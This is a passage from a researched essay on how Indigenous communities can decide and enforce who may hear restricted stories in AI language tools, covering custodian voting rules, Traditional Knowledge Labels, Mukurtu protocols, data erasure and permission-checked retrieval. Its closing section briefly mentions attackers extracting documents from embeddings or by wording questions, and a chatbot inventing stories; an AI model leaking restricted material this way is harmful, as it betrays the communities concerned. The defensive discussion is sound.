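|---|---|---|---|---|
| The elected government | Up to the council | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| The strictest custodian | Initiates only | Refuses | Refuses | Tells |
| The family or clan that holds it | Up to the holders | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| A vote, here among the five | Members only | Refuses | Tells | Tells |
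| The person who recorded it | Open to all | Tells | Tells | Tells |
| Everyone must agree | None yet | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

### Six rules for one story

If the elected government decides, the five custodians can only advise it. Under the constitution of Santa Clara Pueblo, in New Mexico, for example, the council hears the interested parties and then withdraws to a private place. The governor and lieutenant governor must give their views before the vote, but the lieutenant governor does not vote and the governor votes only to break a tie. A developer dealing with a council gets one answer, from a body that can sign a contract and go to court over it, and community members who dislike the answer can elect someone else.

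Esther's reason for the restriction may lie in a part of the story that only initiates are allowed to hear. Councillors who are not initiates would have to take her word for it or break the protocol by listening to that part. In a large nation, a national council would also be ruling on stories from places where most of its members have never lived. In Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest*, the Navajo environmental activist Nicole Horseherder explains that people in the high desert and people in the river valleys have their own local knowledge.

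If the strictest custodian prevails, Esther gets her way against the other four. The case for this rests on which mistakes the community can undo. It can correct an over-refusal next month, but it can't recall a leak. Let L be the harm of a leak and R the harm of an over-refusal, and suppose each of the five custodians is equally likely to be right about the protocol. When an uninitiated member asks for the story, telling it risks a leak with probability 1/5, and refusing risks an over-refusal with probability 4/5. Refusing is the better bet if

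L/5 > 4R/5, that is, if L > 4R.

Many people would accept that a leak is more than four times as bad as making someone wait. But R grows if the refusals go on for years because, as Te Hiku Media warned, nobody may be left to pass the story on.

*Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* takes a similar approach by siding with the Lakota members who object to public access. The larger archive that the work supports is intended for use only within the tribe, so this caution mainly restricts outsiders, whereas Esther's would also restrict members. Under this rule, one person can close any item without giving anything up, and it stays closed until that person relents or dies. There may also be no strictest view. If one custodian says a song is for women only and another says it is for men only, neither is stricter, and a model that obeyed both would have to withhold the song from everyone.

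Many peoples already leave such decisions to the family or clan that holds the item, as the Tlingit do with clan songs. The holders know the conditions attached to a story, and a leak hurts them first. This rule also stops a large clan from opening a small clan's stories. But it settles only who decides, and the holders may be as divided as everyone else. If all five custodians belong to one clan, the rule leaves their disagreement unresolved. If the story belongs to a family that includes only Marie and Esther, the family is split between members only and initiates only. If two clans claim the story, somebody outside both has to choose between them before the rule can apply.

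A vote includes people who hold no office and keep no stories. At San Ildefonso, another pueblo in New Mexico, the people can put any law to a binding referendum if at least half the voters sign a petition, according to the Native American Rights Fund's tribal law page, *Pueblo of San Ildefonso, New Mexico*. Nobody is likely to collect that many signatures over one story. A referendum makes more sense for a general policy, such as whether a chatbot may tell winter stories in July. In a vote on a single story, most voters would be judging something they had never heard, and they could outvote the people responsible for it.

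If only the five custodians vote, counting first choices gives a tie, with two for open to all and two for members only. A better method is to rank the custodians from most open to strictest and take the middle one's position, which is members only. Separate votes on each kind of listener would give the same result, since only two of the five would let a stranger hear the story, four would let an uninitiated member hear it, and all five would let an initiate. Using the median also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. If Esther demanded that Daniel burn the tape, the median would still be members only, but under the strictest-custodian rule he would have to burn it.

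The advantage of letting the recorder decide is that Daniel was in the room, and may be the only living person who knows what his aunt said about the story before he started recording. But making the recording is a poor reason to let him overrule three other custodians, as he would by opening the story to all. The recorder may also be an outsider, as in the Lakota dispute.

The aunt has at least as good a claim as Daniel. In *Not always about you*, Liu, Hatcher and colleagues (2022) report that Master Speakers, fluent members who have taken on apprentices, want "at the very least co-use copyright" over all the data, and want their descendants to inherit it. Under that rule, the aunt's children would have a say in what happens to the tape. It wouldn't make them custodians of the story, and they might disagree with one another too.

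The last rule is to release nothing until all agree. It overrules nobody, and the community takes no irreversible step while anyone objects. But the community has to define agreement. If it seeks agreement for one audience at a time, the model can tell initiates the river story now, because all five custodians accept that initiates may hear it. The outcome is then the same as under the strictest-custodian rule. If the community requires one agreed label for the whole story, the model refuses everyone, including initiates. Requiring a single label makes sense for a short time while people talk, but it gives anyone who prefers silence a reason to prolong the talks.

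### The Guarani Mbya writing assistant

Tenondé Porã is a Guarani Mbya community on the outskirts of São Paulo, on Indigenous land where about 1,500 people live. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes meetings there where everyone could speak and discussion moved at its own pace toward consensus. In 2023 the community invited the researchers, who came from IBM and the University of São Paulo, to try out writing tools at its high school. The Brazilian Report (2023) put the group at about 30 students, who spoke Guarani Mbya fluently but had trouble writing it because their early schooling was in Portuguese.

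Over 14 weekly workshops, the students tried a dictionary, a tool that predicted the next word and a translator between Guarani Mbya and Portuguese. The researchers had built the translator by fine-tuning a German–English one on dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales. At the second workshop they showed a version they knew was bad, so that the students would see them as people who could fail.

Then the community asked the researchers to suspend the work while it deliberated, because it was worried about exposing its language and culture online. It had gotten fast internet only about a year before the project began, and people were still debating which websites and apps to allow. The researchers agreed to stop and assured the community that they had collected no language data.

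Finbow, Storto and colleagues (2026) report in *Processos e Produtos do Projeto "Processamento Ético de Línguas Indígenas"* that the leaders were uncomfortable with machine translation of their language, and that the team discarded the translator, making the pause permanent. The team attributed the leaders' discomfort partly to general alarm about AI after the launch of ChatGPT. It also understood that the leaders feared someone might break into the system and spread religious or political content that the community wanted to protect.

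Tanner and Kerry (2025), in *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?*, accept that communities have good reasons for caution, but count the loss of translation and editing tools as a drawback of keeping a language out of digital systems. The students would have felt much of that loss. But some had told the researchers that they used Guarani Mbya as a private code in the public chat of Free Fire, an online game, and a working translator into Portuguese would let any other player read it. A word predictor wouldn't do that, so the community might have kept the predictor and refused the translator.

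The researchers describe the community as a single party and don't say whether any leaders disagreed or whether the students had a say. The case is therefore good evidence that a community can stop a project, but it offers little evidence about how to settle a dispute among its members. The team could discard the translator partly because its policy was never to release such models or their data, but it had no control over the sources. A New Testament in Guarani Mbya is online, and Pinhanez and colleagues got 7,310 aligned sentence pairs from it for other experiments. Someone less scrupulous could build a translator from the same text.

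Members of the villages of Itaóca Tupi and Barigui attended the first meeting with the Mbya and asked the team to help revive their own language, Guarani Nhandewa. That project produces games and teaching materials without AI. The team also went on to work with Nheengatu, which Baré communities in the Amazon speak. Pinhanez, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Designing a writing assistant for the Nheengatu Language* that an assembly of a local organisation approved the idea in April 2024. Two communities volunteered to host it, and in May 2025 both signed an agreement with the university and the regional Indigenous federation. Two teachers then corrected dictionary entries and picked out words unsuitable for a classroom. Most projects will probably divide the work the same way, with an assembly deciding whether to have a tool and a couple of people deciding what it says in class.

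The community had also agreed to the Guarani Mbya project at the start, but that approval didn't protect it. Having the argument before anyone builds a prototype might help. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting in San Cristóbal de las Casas, Mexico, where fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol discussed whether they wanted to engage with AI at all. The Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil holds that communities themselves should decide whether they need AI.

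### When a vote contradicts itself

The custodians of the river story could vote without trouble because their positions can be ordered along a line. Voting can go wrong when a protocol depends on several conditions, as protocols often do, even if everyone votes honestly and reasons well. Suppose a community restricts a story if it belongs to clan X and clan X's stories of that kind are restricted, and otherwise leaves it open. Three elders consider one story.

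| | Does it belong to clan X? | Are clan X's stories of that kind restricted? | So is this story restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First elder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second elder | Yes | No | No |
| Third elder | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three elders hold that the story belongs to clan X, and two hold that clan X's stories of that kind are restricted. Together, these majority views imply that the story is restricted, yet two of the elders hold that it is open. No elder has made a mistake. The conflict arises because only the first elder belongs to both majorities.

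Legal scholars noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges, where one majority can find that there was a valid contract, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant owes nothing. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any combination of views, so long as each person's own views are consistent, and that count everyone equally and apply the same standard to every statement. No such procedure can guarantee a group position that answers every question, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from it.

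The proof for the three elders uses three statements: the story belongs to clan X, clan X's stories of that kind are restricted, and the first two statements are not both true. Exactly two elders accept each statement, so a procedure that counts elders equally and treats statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. It can't accept all three, because they contradict one another. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because the group would have to hold that the story isn't clan X's, that clan X's stories of that kind aren't restricted, and that the first two statements are both true.

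The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List whose result is harder to avoid. Suppose the group's view on each statement depends only on what members think of that statement, and the group accepts any statement they all accept. On questions linked like these, the only procedure that always gives complete and consistent answers is to adopt one fixed person's views every time, as the community would if it let Daniel decide everything.

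The less drastic solutions each have a drawback. The elders could vote only on the two conditions and accept what follows, which makes the story restricted, or vote only on the story itself, which leaves it open. List and Pettit point out that nothing marks certain statements as the ones to settle first. An elder who remembers hearing the story at a public feast may be surer that it is open than of who owns it, and may infer who owns it from the fact that it is open. Voting on the conditions also gives elders a reason to lie. If the second elder, who wants the story open, falsely says that it doesn't belong to clan X, the first condition fails by two to one and the story stays open.

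The elders could instead demand a larger majority. List and Pettit show that, with three linked statements, requiring more than two-thirds support for each prevents contradictions. Among 30 elders that means at least 21, but among three it means all of them, and these three would decide nothing. Discussion may help if it brings people's views close enough to lying along a line for majority voting to work as it did for the river.

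Perhaps the most natural solution is for all the elders to vote on whose story it is. If it belongs to clan X, that clan alone could then say whether it restricts such stories. This combines a vote with the clan rule and fits the way many communities already divide responsibility. It fails if clan X is itself split.

A developer can decide the outcome without noticing, through the design of the form that the elders fill in for each story. If the form has one box for the owner and another for the owner's rule, and the elders fill in each by majority vote, the software will mark this story as restricted and the model will refuse to tell it. If the form has a single box for whether the model may tell the story, the majority will answer yes and the model will tell it. The elders hold the same opinions in both cases, so they should choose the form, or at least know that there is a choice.

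### Members who disagree with the ruling

Every one of these rules except unanimity can bind members who oppose the result, and unanimity among elders still leaves out everyone who isn't an elder. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, from internal restrictions, which limit members' freedom to question or revise the group's traditions. Kymlicka defends many external protections and objects to internal restrictions, but doesn't conclude that a state may simply overturn those restrictions. Except in extreme cases such as slavery, Kymlicka thinks outsiders should argue against them and support reformers within the group.

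Marie and Joseph's position on the river story is purely an external protection. Esther's also keeps the story from members, but that alone doesn't make it an internal restriction in Kymlicka's sense, since a community that teaches in stages can still let people argue about the stages. A model could withhold the story and preserve that freedom by explaining how to challenge the ruling. It would undermine the freedom if it refused to discuss the restriction or passed on the names of members who asked about it.

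Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), replied that Kymlicka's test misses most of the harm, because much control over women is informal, happens at home and appears in no written rule. Okin wanted women, and young women in particular, to take part when a group negotiates its rights, because older women may have come to enforce the customs that disadvantage them. Her argument is a problem for any project that treats consulting the elders as consulting the community. At San Ramón, consulting only the all-male council would have left out Ellie, a main contributor to the dictionary. But a protocol that mentions sex doesn't necessarily put women beneath men. Warlpiri women hold ceremonial knowledge that is closed to men, and they would lose that exclusivity if a reform opened everything to everyone.

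Members who live away have a different complaint. In the Hula project, they give between 10 and 100 kina each to a prize pool, which pays translators, most of them in the village, a tenth of a kina per sentence. Their contributions give them a stake in the language, but the four reviewers approve the sentences. Members in town may also need a chatbot more than people who can ask a relative in person. They could reasonably have a vote on what the tool should do for learners, while decisions about the river story stay with its custodians.

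The result of a vote also depends on who can vote. Santa Clara Pueblo passed a membership ordinance in 1939 that admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man two years later. Their children grew up on the reservation, but they could not vote in tribal elections or inherit their mother's home, and they had no right to stay on the reservation after her death. Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued, arguing that the ordinance violated the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give everyone under their jurisdiction equal protection of the laws.

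The trial court ruled for the Pueblo, reasoning that the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditional values to keep because "they must live with the decision every day". The appeals court reversed. It thought the ordinance was too recent, and too poor a guide to who was culturally Santa Claran, to justify treating women differently. It also thought Congress must have meant to allow such suits, since otherwise the Act would be "a mere unenforceable declaration of principles".

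In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed again, without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. It held that tribes are immune from such suits unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Under the Act, Congress had deliberately given federal courts only the power to review whether a tribe is holding someone unlawfully. Other complaints belonged in tribal forums, which might be better placed to weigh questions of tradition. If an American sued a tribe in federal court because they thought its chatbot had wrongly refused them a story, the court would probably leave that complaint to tribal forums too.

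Members eventually voted overwhelmingly for a new policy, as *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reported. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title 4 Tribal Membership Chapters 25 26* (2025) dates the repeal to 18 December 2014, more than 36 years after the Supreme Court's decision. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026) now provides for applicants whose families the old law excluded for generations. Defenders of self-government can point out that the Pueblo corrected itself. But the old rule barred Audrey Martinez from voting, even on whether to change it, and a "members only" label on the river story would have kept the story from her for as long as that rule lasted.

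### What leaving means for someone whose voice is in the data

Chandran Kukathas would rely less on reform. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas argues that a group's authority over its members rests on their acceptance of it, and that they most need the freedom to leave. Kukathas wants outsiders to protect that freedom and otherwise not interfere, even if the group is illiberal. Kukathas adds that people can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by going. In a 2002 article, *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, Okin had already objected to Kukathas's earlier writings on the right to leave, arguing that the members with most reason to leave are often the least able to. Girls with little schooling who marry young have few places to go. Julia Martinez could have left, but only by giving up the home and community that she was trying to secure for her children.

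A synthetic voice can stay in use after the person it was trained on leaves the community, though both sides of that argument assume that nothing of her stays behind. Suppose Ruth recorded forty stories for the language programme, which used them to train a synthetic voice. She then falls out with the other custodians and moves away. She can refuse to record more, but children in the village will still hear her voice, perhaps reading out the rulings that made her leave. Even if the programme deletes the tapes at her request, the trained voice will still work.

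Liu and colleagues recommend giving speakers physical copies of everything and letting them ask for gossip or sensitive passages to be removed before anyone makes the material available. They also recommend a co-use copyright, which would only partly help Ruth. She could keep copies, use them as she liked and leave them to her grandchildren, but the community could also go on using the recordings. To have the synthetic voice turned off, she would need a separate promise, preferably made by the programme before she started recording.

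Keeping such a promise could take a lot of data away from a small community. Liu and colleagues imagine a community with a handful of elders fluent in its language. In five years it records and transcribes about 16 hours of speech, only six of them entirely in the language. If five elders had contributed equally to those six hours, withdrawing one elder's share would remove more than an hour. These numbers are plausible, since the Karuk of northern California have about 25 speakers, five of them Master Speakers.

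Ruth has a strong claim to take back the recordings of her voice wherever she lives, but the river story was never hers alone, and leaving doesn't entitle her to remove it from the community or open it to everyone. Joseph could record it again for the members in his own voice. If Ruth was the last person who knew a particular verse, though, withdrawing her recording would mean losing that verse, and the programme should tell her so before she decides.

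## Turning a ruling into labels on the data

Suppose the custodians of the river story have voted for the middle position, which restricts the story to members of the community. Daniel's transcript is still an ordinary text file. Before the chatbot can treat it differently from a recipe, someone has to attach the ruling to the file in a form that software can look up.

### A record for the river story

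The record could be short.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | River story as Daniel's aunt told it (recording and transcript) |
| Access group | Members of the community |
| Who ruled | Ruth, Daniel, Marie, Joseph and Esther, by vote |
| Who dissented | Ruth and Daniel (open to everyone); Esther (initiates only) |
| Date | 12 March 2026 |
| Date of review | 12 March 2028 |

When someone asks for the story, the software needs only the item, the access group and a way to check who is a member. The other fields are mainly for people. The item field needs care because this entry covers only the aunt's telling. If Joseph records his own version next year, it will need a separate ruling.

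When the custodians make a ruling, they should also decide what happens if the review date passes and they haven't met, because otherwise a programmer will decide for them. The old ruling could continue, or the story could close to everyone until they meet. Either rule would give someone a reason to skip the review.

The vote produced a ruling even though three of the five custodians dissented, because they dissented in opposite directions. The words "members only" don't show how close the ruling was. If Marie came round to Ruth and Daniel's view, three of the five would want the story open to everyone, and the median would move to that position. Restricting it to initiates would require both Marie and Joseph to change their minds. Whoever reopens the question in 2028 can see this from the record, even if some of the five have died by then. A note like this from 2005, in Delores Taken Alive's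 own words, would be very useful to both sides of the Lakota dispute.

Reasons are even more useful than names. If Esther objected because of one passage and the community later cuts it, she may no longer object. But her reason may also reveal what she is protecting. A stranger who reads "One part near the end is for initiates" has already learned more than they should.

Some communities will have other reasons not to record dissent. At San Ramón, where leaders control housing and jobs, families could lose either if a relative were listed as opposing a ruling. A company that wanted the river story could find Daniel in the record and go straight to him for permission. Where people talk until they agree and then stand behind the result, a written record of the minority view can revive an argument that everyone had dropped. And in Aboriginal communities that avoid the names of the recently dead,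 the record itself may have to be closed when a custodian dies.

Leaving out the names doesn't help much in a group of five, since anyone who knows them will guess who wanted the story kept for initiates. The custodians might do better to keep the full record themselves and give the software only the item, the access group and the dates. Either way, the record should stay out of the training data, or the chatbot may learn who voted for what.

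### What the Traditional Knowledge Labels do

Communities that want ready-made labels can use the Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels of Local Contexts, a non-profit incorporated in the Navajo Nation in 2022. Local Contexts' *Traditional Knowledge and Biocultural Labels* (2023) lists twenty TK Labels. Some identify whose material it is, such as a clan's or a family's, while others describe the protocol or the uses the community permits.

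TK Seasonal is for material that people traditionally hear or use at a particular time of year. TK Men Restricted and TK Women Restricted are for secret or ceremonial material that only authorised men or women may use. Their template includes "and/or initiated" in brackets, which the community can keep or delete. TK Men General and TK Women General are milder versions for material that is usually for the men or the women of the community as a whole. TK Secret/Sacred is for material that was "never free, public, or available for everyone at any time". A community can translate a label's title and rewrite its description, but nobody may alter the icon, so that museums and archives everywhere will recognise it.

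The labels inform people and don't enforce anything. The template for restricted women's material contains a request for outsiders who have come across the material "to not download, copy, remix or otherwise circulate" it. An older page, Local Contexts' *TK Labels*, calls the labels "an educative and informational strategy", and in July 2026 Local Contexts described them as "extra-legal mechanisms" that work outside existing legislation. A request makes sense for material already in circulation, which is what most of the restrictive labels are for. Local Contexts' *TK Secret / Sacred (TK SS)*, for example, recommends that label for secret material "that is openly circulating". Acoma could put it on the online copies of its origin myth, if the sites agreed, and a considerate reader might close the page, but a program that collects text for a base model would probably copy the myth without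 the label.

Software can act on a label if someone writes a rule for it. Each label that a community customises through the Local Contexts website gets a permanent identifier, so a developer could have a training script skip every file that carries that identifier. The script would enforce the label only in that developer's project.

Only a community account can apply a label, and an authorised representative of the community has to confirm the account. Local Contexts reports that some communities have set up a committee for this, while others send proposed labels to a tribal council or board. Esther could not put TK Secret/Sacred on the transcript by herself, and neither could a clan with no say over the account. Local Contexts' *Labels* advises communities to agree on how they will decide before they choose any labels, but leaves the method to them.

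The same page recommends wording each label broadly enough to reuse across projects, so a label is a poor place for the details of the river ruling. The closest fit is probably TK Community Use Only, with the record kept elsewhere. A label has an icon, a title, a description and an identifier, so any dissent would have to go in the description, where outsiders could read it. Before the vote, the custodians might have used TK Culturally Sensitive, since one of its purposes is to show that a community is still vetting something.

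### How Mukurtu checks who is asking

Mukurtu, an archive system, does enforce access rules. The anthropologist Kimberly Christen developed it with Warumungu people in Australia's Northern Territory, who wanted somewhere to keep their own materials and those museums had returned. Debenport dates the work to 2002 and reports that Christen's Warumungu colleagues were dissatisfied with the existing options. A *mukurtu* is a dilly bag that holds sacred items. According to Mukurtu, people reach the bag's contents by behaving responsibly and getting permission from knowledgeable leaders.

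According to Washington State University's WSU News, the original archive followed Warumungu rules of everyday conduct. Men do not view women's rituals. People who belong to one country (an area of ancestral land) need permission to see images from another. Families do not view images of relatives who have died.

The current version, Mukurtu 4, turns such rules into lists of people. Mukurtu's *Understanding Communities and Cultural Protocols* explains that every item and recording must belong to at least one "cultural protocol". An open protocol admits any visitor, while a strict one admits only logged-in users on a list kept by a protocol steward. A community can also set up a protocol for items under review, where the river transcript could have been kept until the vote.

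The steward therefore has a lot of power. At a place like San Ramón, a steward in the language programme could admit Michael, the Keiwa speaker whom the tribal government removed from its rolls, although the government could presumably replace the steward. Stewards can also edit and delete everything under their protocol, so the steward of an initiates' list should be an initiate. The only person in the office who knows the software may not be one.

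An item can belong to several protocols, and Mukurtu's *Understanding Sharing Settings* describes a choice between "Any" and "All". Suppose a volunteer, unsure how to file the river story, puts it under both "Members" and "Initiates". With "Any", every member can open it, as Marie and Joseph wanted. With "All", only people on both lists can open it, which limits it to initiates, as Esther wanted. The default is "All", so a volunteer who leaves the setting alone applies the strictest-custodian rule, whatever the vote decided. Changing the setting later on the story's page does not automatically change it for the recording on that page, so someone has to check both.

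Mukurtu can also display TK Labels beside an item, but they do not control access to it. If someone gave a page the TK Secret/Sacred label but filed it under an open protocol, any visitor could still read the page.

Debenport compares Mukurtu with Ethnologue, a language catalogue run by SIL, a missionary organisation that translates the New Testament. Ethnologue listed 7,117 living languages in 2020 and has limited free use since 2015. Debenport asked whether Indigenous students could use it for free because of their backgrounds, and a representative replied that they would need to contribute data. Debenport could have qualified by supplying information about Keiwa, but that would have broken a long-standing agreement with Pueblo colleagues.

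Ethnologue and Mukurtu both restrict access, but Ethnologue admits people who pay or contribute, while Mukurtu admits people according to their standing in the community. Ethnologue also gives free basic access in poorer countries, which doesn't help a Pueblo member in New Mexico. The comparison is a little uneven because Ethnologue is a catalogue that links to grammars and dictionaries elsewhere, while Mukurtu is software for holding the materials themselves. Still, a developer who puts a community's chatbot behind a subscription restricts access the way Ethnologue does, and a stranger who can pay will get the river story before a member who can't. San Pedro has chosen to base access on community standing, and a recent grant will help it set up a Mukurtu archive.

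### Erasing material before sharing it

Membership lists don't help when a project plans to release its data to everyone. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English, which around 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak. The researchers expected to make the recordings openly available, subject to further advice from an Indigenous committee, so they planned to leave out sensitive material altogether.

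In earlier research, Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, a Nyungar researcher, had recorded yarning, a form of group conversation and storytelling without set questions. People had spoken about dispossession, trauma and suicide, and those recordings remain closed. For the Google project, the two researchers began by recommending prompts and storyboards on general topics instead, which an Indigenous-owned company designed.

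After collection, Collard was to lead Indigenous research assistants Narrier and Jones in checking every recording and transcript. They would erase anything culturally unsafe before the data went to others. Hutchinson and colleagues' examples of unsafe material include stories of specific people and places, Indigenous knowledge, trauma and loss.

Erasure is safer than labelling because later users can ignore a label. But it applies to every listener. If the team keeps no closed copy, even the speaker's grandchildren lose the story, and no later ruling can reopen it. Erasure may also make the remaining speech less like everyday conversation, because people talk a great deal about particular people and places.

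The screeners' knowledge is another limit. The speakers were to come from south-west Western Australia, the Pilbara, Queensland and Alice Springs, and the paper acknowledges that the project's Indigenous staff cannot represent all those cultures. A Nyungar screener might not know that a place mentioned by someone from the Pilbara belongs to a restricted story. The plan also has no rule for a passage that one screener would erase and another would keep. If one objection is enough to erase a passage, the project has adopted Esther's rule, except that it deletes the passage instead of labelling it.

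### Where labels fail

Labels usually apply to whole files, but only one sentence in a file may be secret. Suppose the river transcript has 80 sentences and Esther is worried only about sentence 41. If the file is labelled "initiates only", members lose 79 sentences they could have heard. If it is labelled "members only", the chatbot may leak sentence 41. Someone has to label the sentence itself, and that person must be an initiate, which excludes most of the people a language programme could hire to prepare data.

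Chunks in a retrieval system often overlap, so the same sentence can appear in more than one. If each chunk has 12 sentences and a new one starts every 10, sentence 41 is in both the chunk covering sentences 31 to 42 and the one covering 41 to 52. If that sentence contains a secret, restricting only one chunk leaves the secret in the other. A label may also cover less than people expect. Mukurtu's *Using Labels and Notices* warns that a label on a collection or word list applies only to that page, not to the items inside.

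Labels also tend to disappear when developers prepare text for training. Developers commonly merge hundreds of documents into a few large files, and if a label is stored in a database column or on a web page, the merge may copy the text without it. After that, someone would have to read through the files to find the river story. Developers can avoid this by filtering before they merge and keeping an item number with every passage.

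Even a label that survives the merge can be out of date. Local Contexts offers labels through a live connection, which picks up a community's later changes, or as a download, which does not. A training set works like a download. If the language programme copies a story in March and the custodians restrict it in June, a model trained in September will follow the March ruling unless someone checks again. Software upgrades can also stop communities from changing their labels. According to Mukurtu's *Understanding Legacy Traditional Knowledge Labels*, labels that communities made in version 3 still appear in version 4, but nobody can customise them any longer.

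A shared format might help preserve some labels. In November 2025 the engineering association IEEE (2025) published a voluntary recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data. The Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* lists artificial intelligence among the fields that could use it. Developers could use a record of where a story came from to find out whom to ask, but they would still have to ask who may hear it.

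Merging also shrinks the audience that a model can safely serve. Suppose a model might repeat any text in its training data, and let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the access groups of those texts. The only people who can use it without risk of a leak are those who belong to every group:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

If the training data includes the river story for members and another story for initiates, only initiates can safely use the model. If the programme then adds one song for women only and one for men only, nobody can safely use it. To avoid this, the community can leave restricted items out of the training data, train separate models for different groups, or keep the items in a separate store that checks each user's permissions.

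Two texts that are each correctly labeled as open to everyone can together reveal something restricted. Suppose the place where initiates gather is secret. An open list of place names records that Otter Bend is the only spot on the river with white clay. In an open interview, a grandmother remembers her brothers coming home from their initiation with white clay on their hands. A chatbot with access to both texts could work out the place for anyone who asked.

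Checking whether items reveal a secret when combined is laborious. A collection of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 items make 499,500 pairs, and some secrets may take three items to reveal. Custodians could work faster by listing the facts they most want to protect and looking for anything that points to them. But that list would be the most sensitive document in the archive, and the people searching would have to be allowed to read it.

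A fixed label can't show whether something may be shared when the rule depends on the season or the listener. The template in Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal (TK S)* refers to "a particular time of year" and gives no dates, so the community has to supply them or, for the heron story, say where there has to be snow. Mukurtu lists seasonal protocols among its common examples, but explains that all protocols work the same way, as lists of who may enter. So a steward would apparently have to open the heron story at the first snow and close it at the thaw.

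The Warumungu rule about images of the dead is even harder. To apply it to a photograph of ten people, the software would need a record of how each viewer is related to each person in it, and someone would have to update that record after every death. Even then, the software could identify only the account that had logged in, so a girl who borrowed her aunt's tablet would see whatever her aunt is allowed to see.

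A label can also reveal that there is a secret. In one of Mukurtu's examples, a dancer opens an item and sees that it also belongs to a protocol called "Singers Only", though the dancer can't open that protocol's page. Mukurtu's *Manage Media Access with Cultural Protocols* describes how to put a closed recording on an open page so that people know it exists. Some communities will want this, because a young member can then learn that a story exists and whom to ask for it. Others may want to keep even the existence of a ceremony secret. For them, a TK Secret/Sacred label would be a risk even on an unpublished file, because a thief could use it to pick out the file.

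They could use a neutral code such as "Group 3" and let the custodians keep the key. Mukurtu instead recommends names that describe who should have access. These names are easier for staff to use and more informative for outsiders.

A community may also decline to label something. Local Contexts has a status for this, "No Labels Pending", and notes that a community could have many reasons for choosing it. An unlabelled item might be open, undecided or too secret to mark, so a cautious developer would keep it closed until someone with authority had ruled on it. A community with thousands of unlabelled recipes and greetings would then need to rule on whole categories at once, so that its chatbot could use everyday material.

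## Where restricted knowledge is kept, and how it can be withdrawn

A label records who may hear the river story, but whether the chatbot can act on that label depends on where the language programme puts Daniel's transcript. The programme can leave the transcript out, keep it in a document store that checks permissions, use it to train an adapter that only one access group can use, or use it to train a single model that answers everybody.

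| Where the story goes | When someone asks for it | What can leak | Cost to a small community | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The model has no transcript to tell it from, but may invent a version | Only what the base model already knew | No computing, but learners must find a custodian | Nothing to withdraw |
| Document store with permissions | The system searches what the person may read and gives the results to the model | Wrongly labelled chunks, the search index, saved conversations | Logins, a server and a search tool that can handle the language | Delete the document, its chunks and its index entries |
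| One adapter per access group | The system loads only adapters the person may use | Stolen adapter files or logins | A training run for each group, or each combination of groups | Delete the adapter, or retrain it without the story |
| One shared model | The same weights answer everybody | Anything in the training data | One training run | Retrain the model, or attempt unlearning |

### Leaving the story out

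If the transcript never enters the system, the chatbot can't leak it and a later council has nothing to remove. But members then have to find one of the five custodians to hear the story, and if all five die before anyone has learned it, the members' children will have no one to hear it from.

A chatbot without the river story may still invent a version of it. The Waikato models answered questions about Māori tribes although the team had given them no material on the subject. A member who asks for the story could get a fluent invention and repeat it to her children. The programme could reduce that risk by adding a note to the document store that refers members to Ruth or Joseph, if the custodians are willing to disclose that the story exists.

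Leaving material out of training seems to work better than suppressing it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. One story would be far easier to put back than a branch of biology, so a community can't count on the same resistance if strangers can retrain its model.

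The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone included it alongside a question. That is a weakness if the subject is weapons, but it could be useful to a community that wants to keep its stories out of the weights and supply them from a separate store.

### A document store that checks who is asking

Suppose the transcript is in the store and an uninitiated member logs in and asks for it. The system looks up her groups and searches only the documents those groups may read. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025), though mostly about adapters, also places this check in the search engine. The check has to come before the model reads anything because, as *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, permission to retrieve a chunk no longer limits what the model writes once the chunk has reached it. For example, if an initiate leaves a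 conversation open on a shared tablet, the next person can ask the chatbot to repeat what it just told the initiate.

The index needs protection too. Search tools commonly turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to chunks with similar meanings. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers can extract sensitive information from embeddings. Attackers can also word questions so that a model reveals private documents. The permission check stops this, because a search that skips a document can't return it, but it doesn't protect the data if a contractor takes a copy of the index home.

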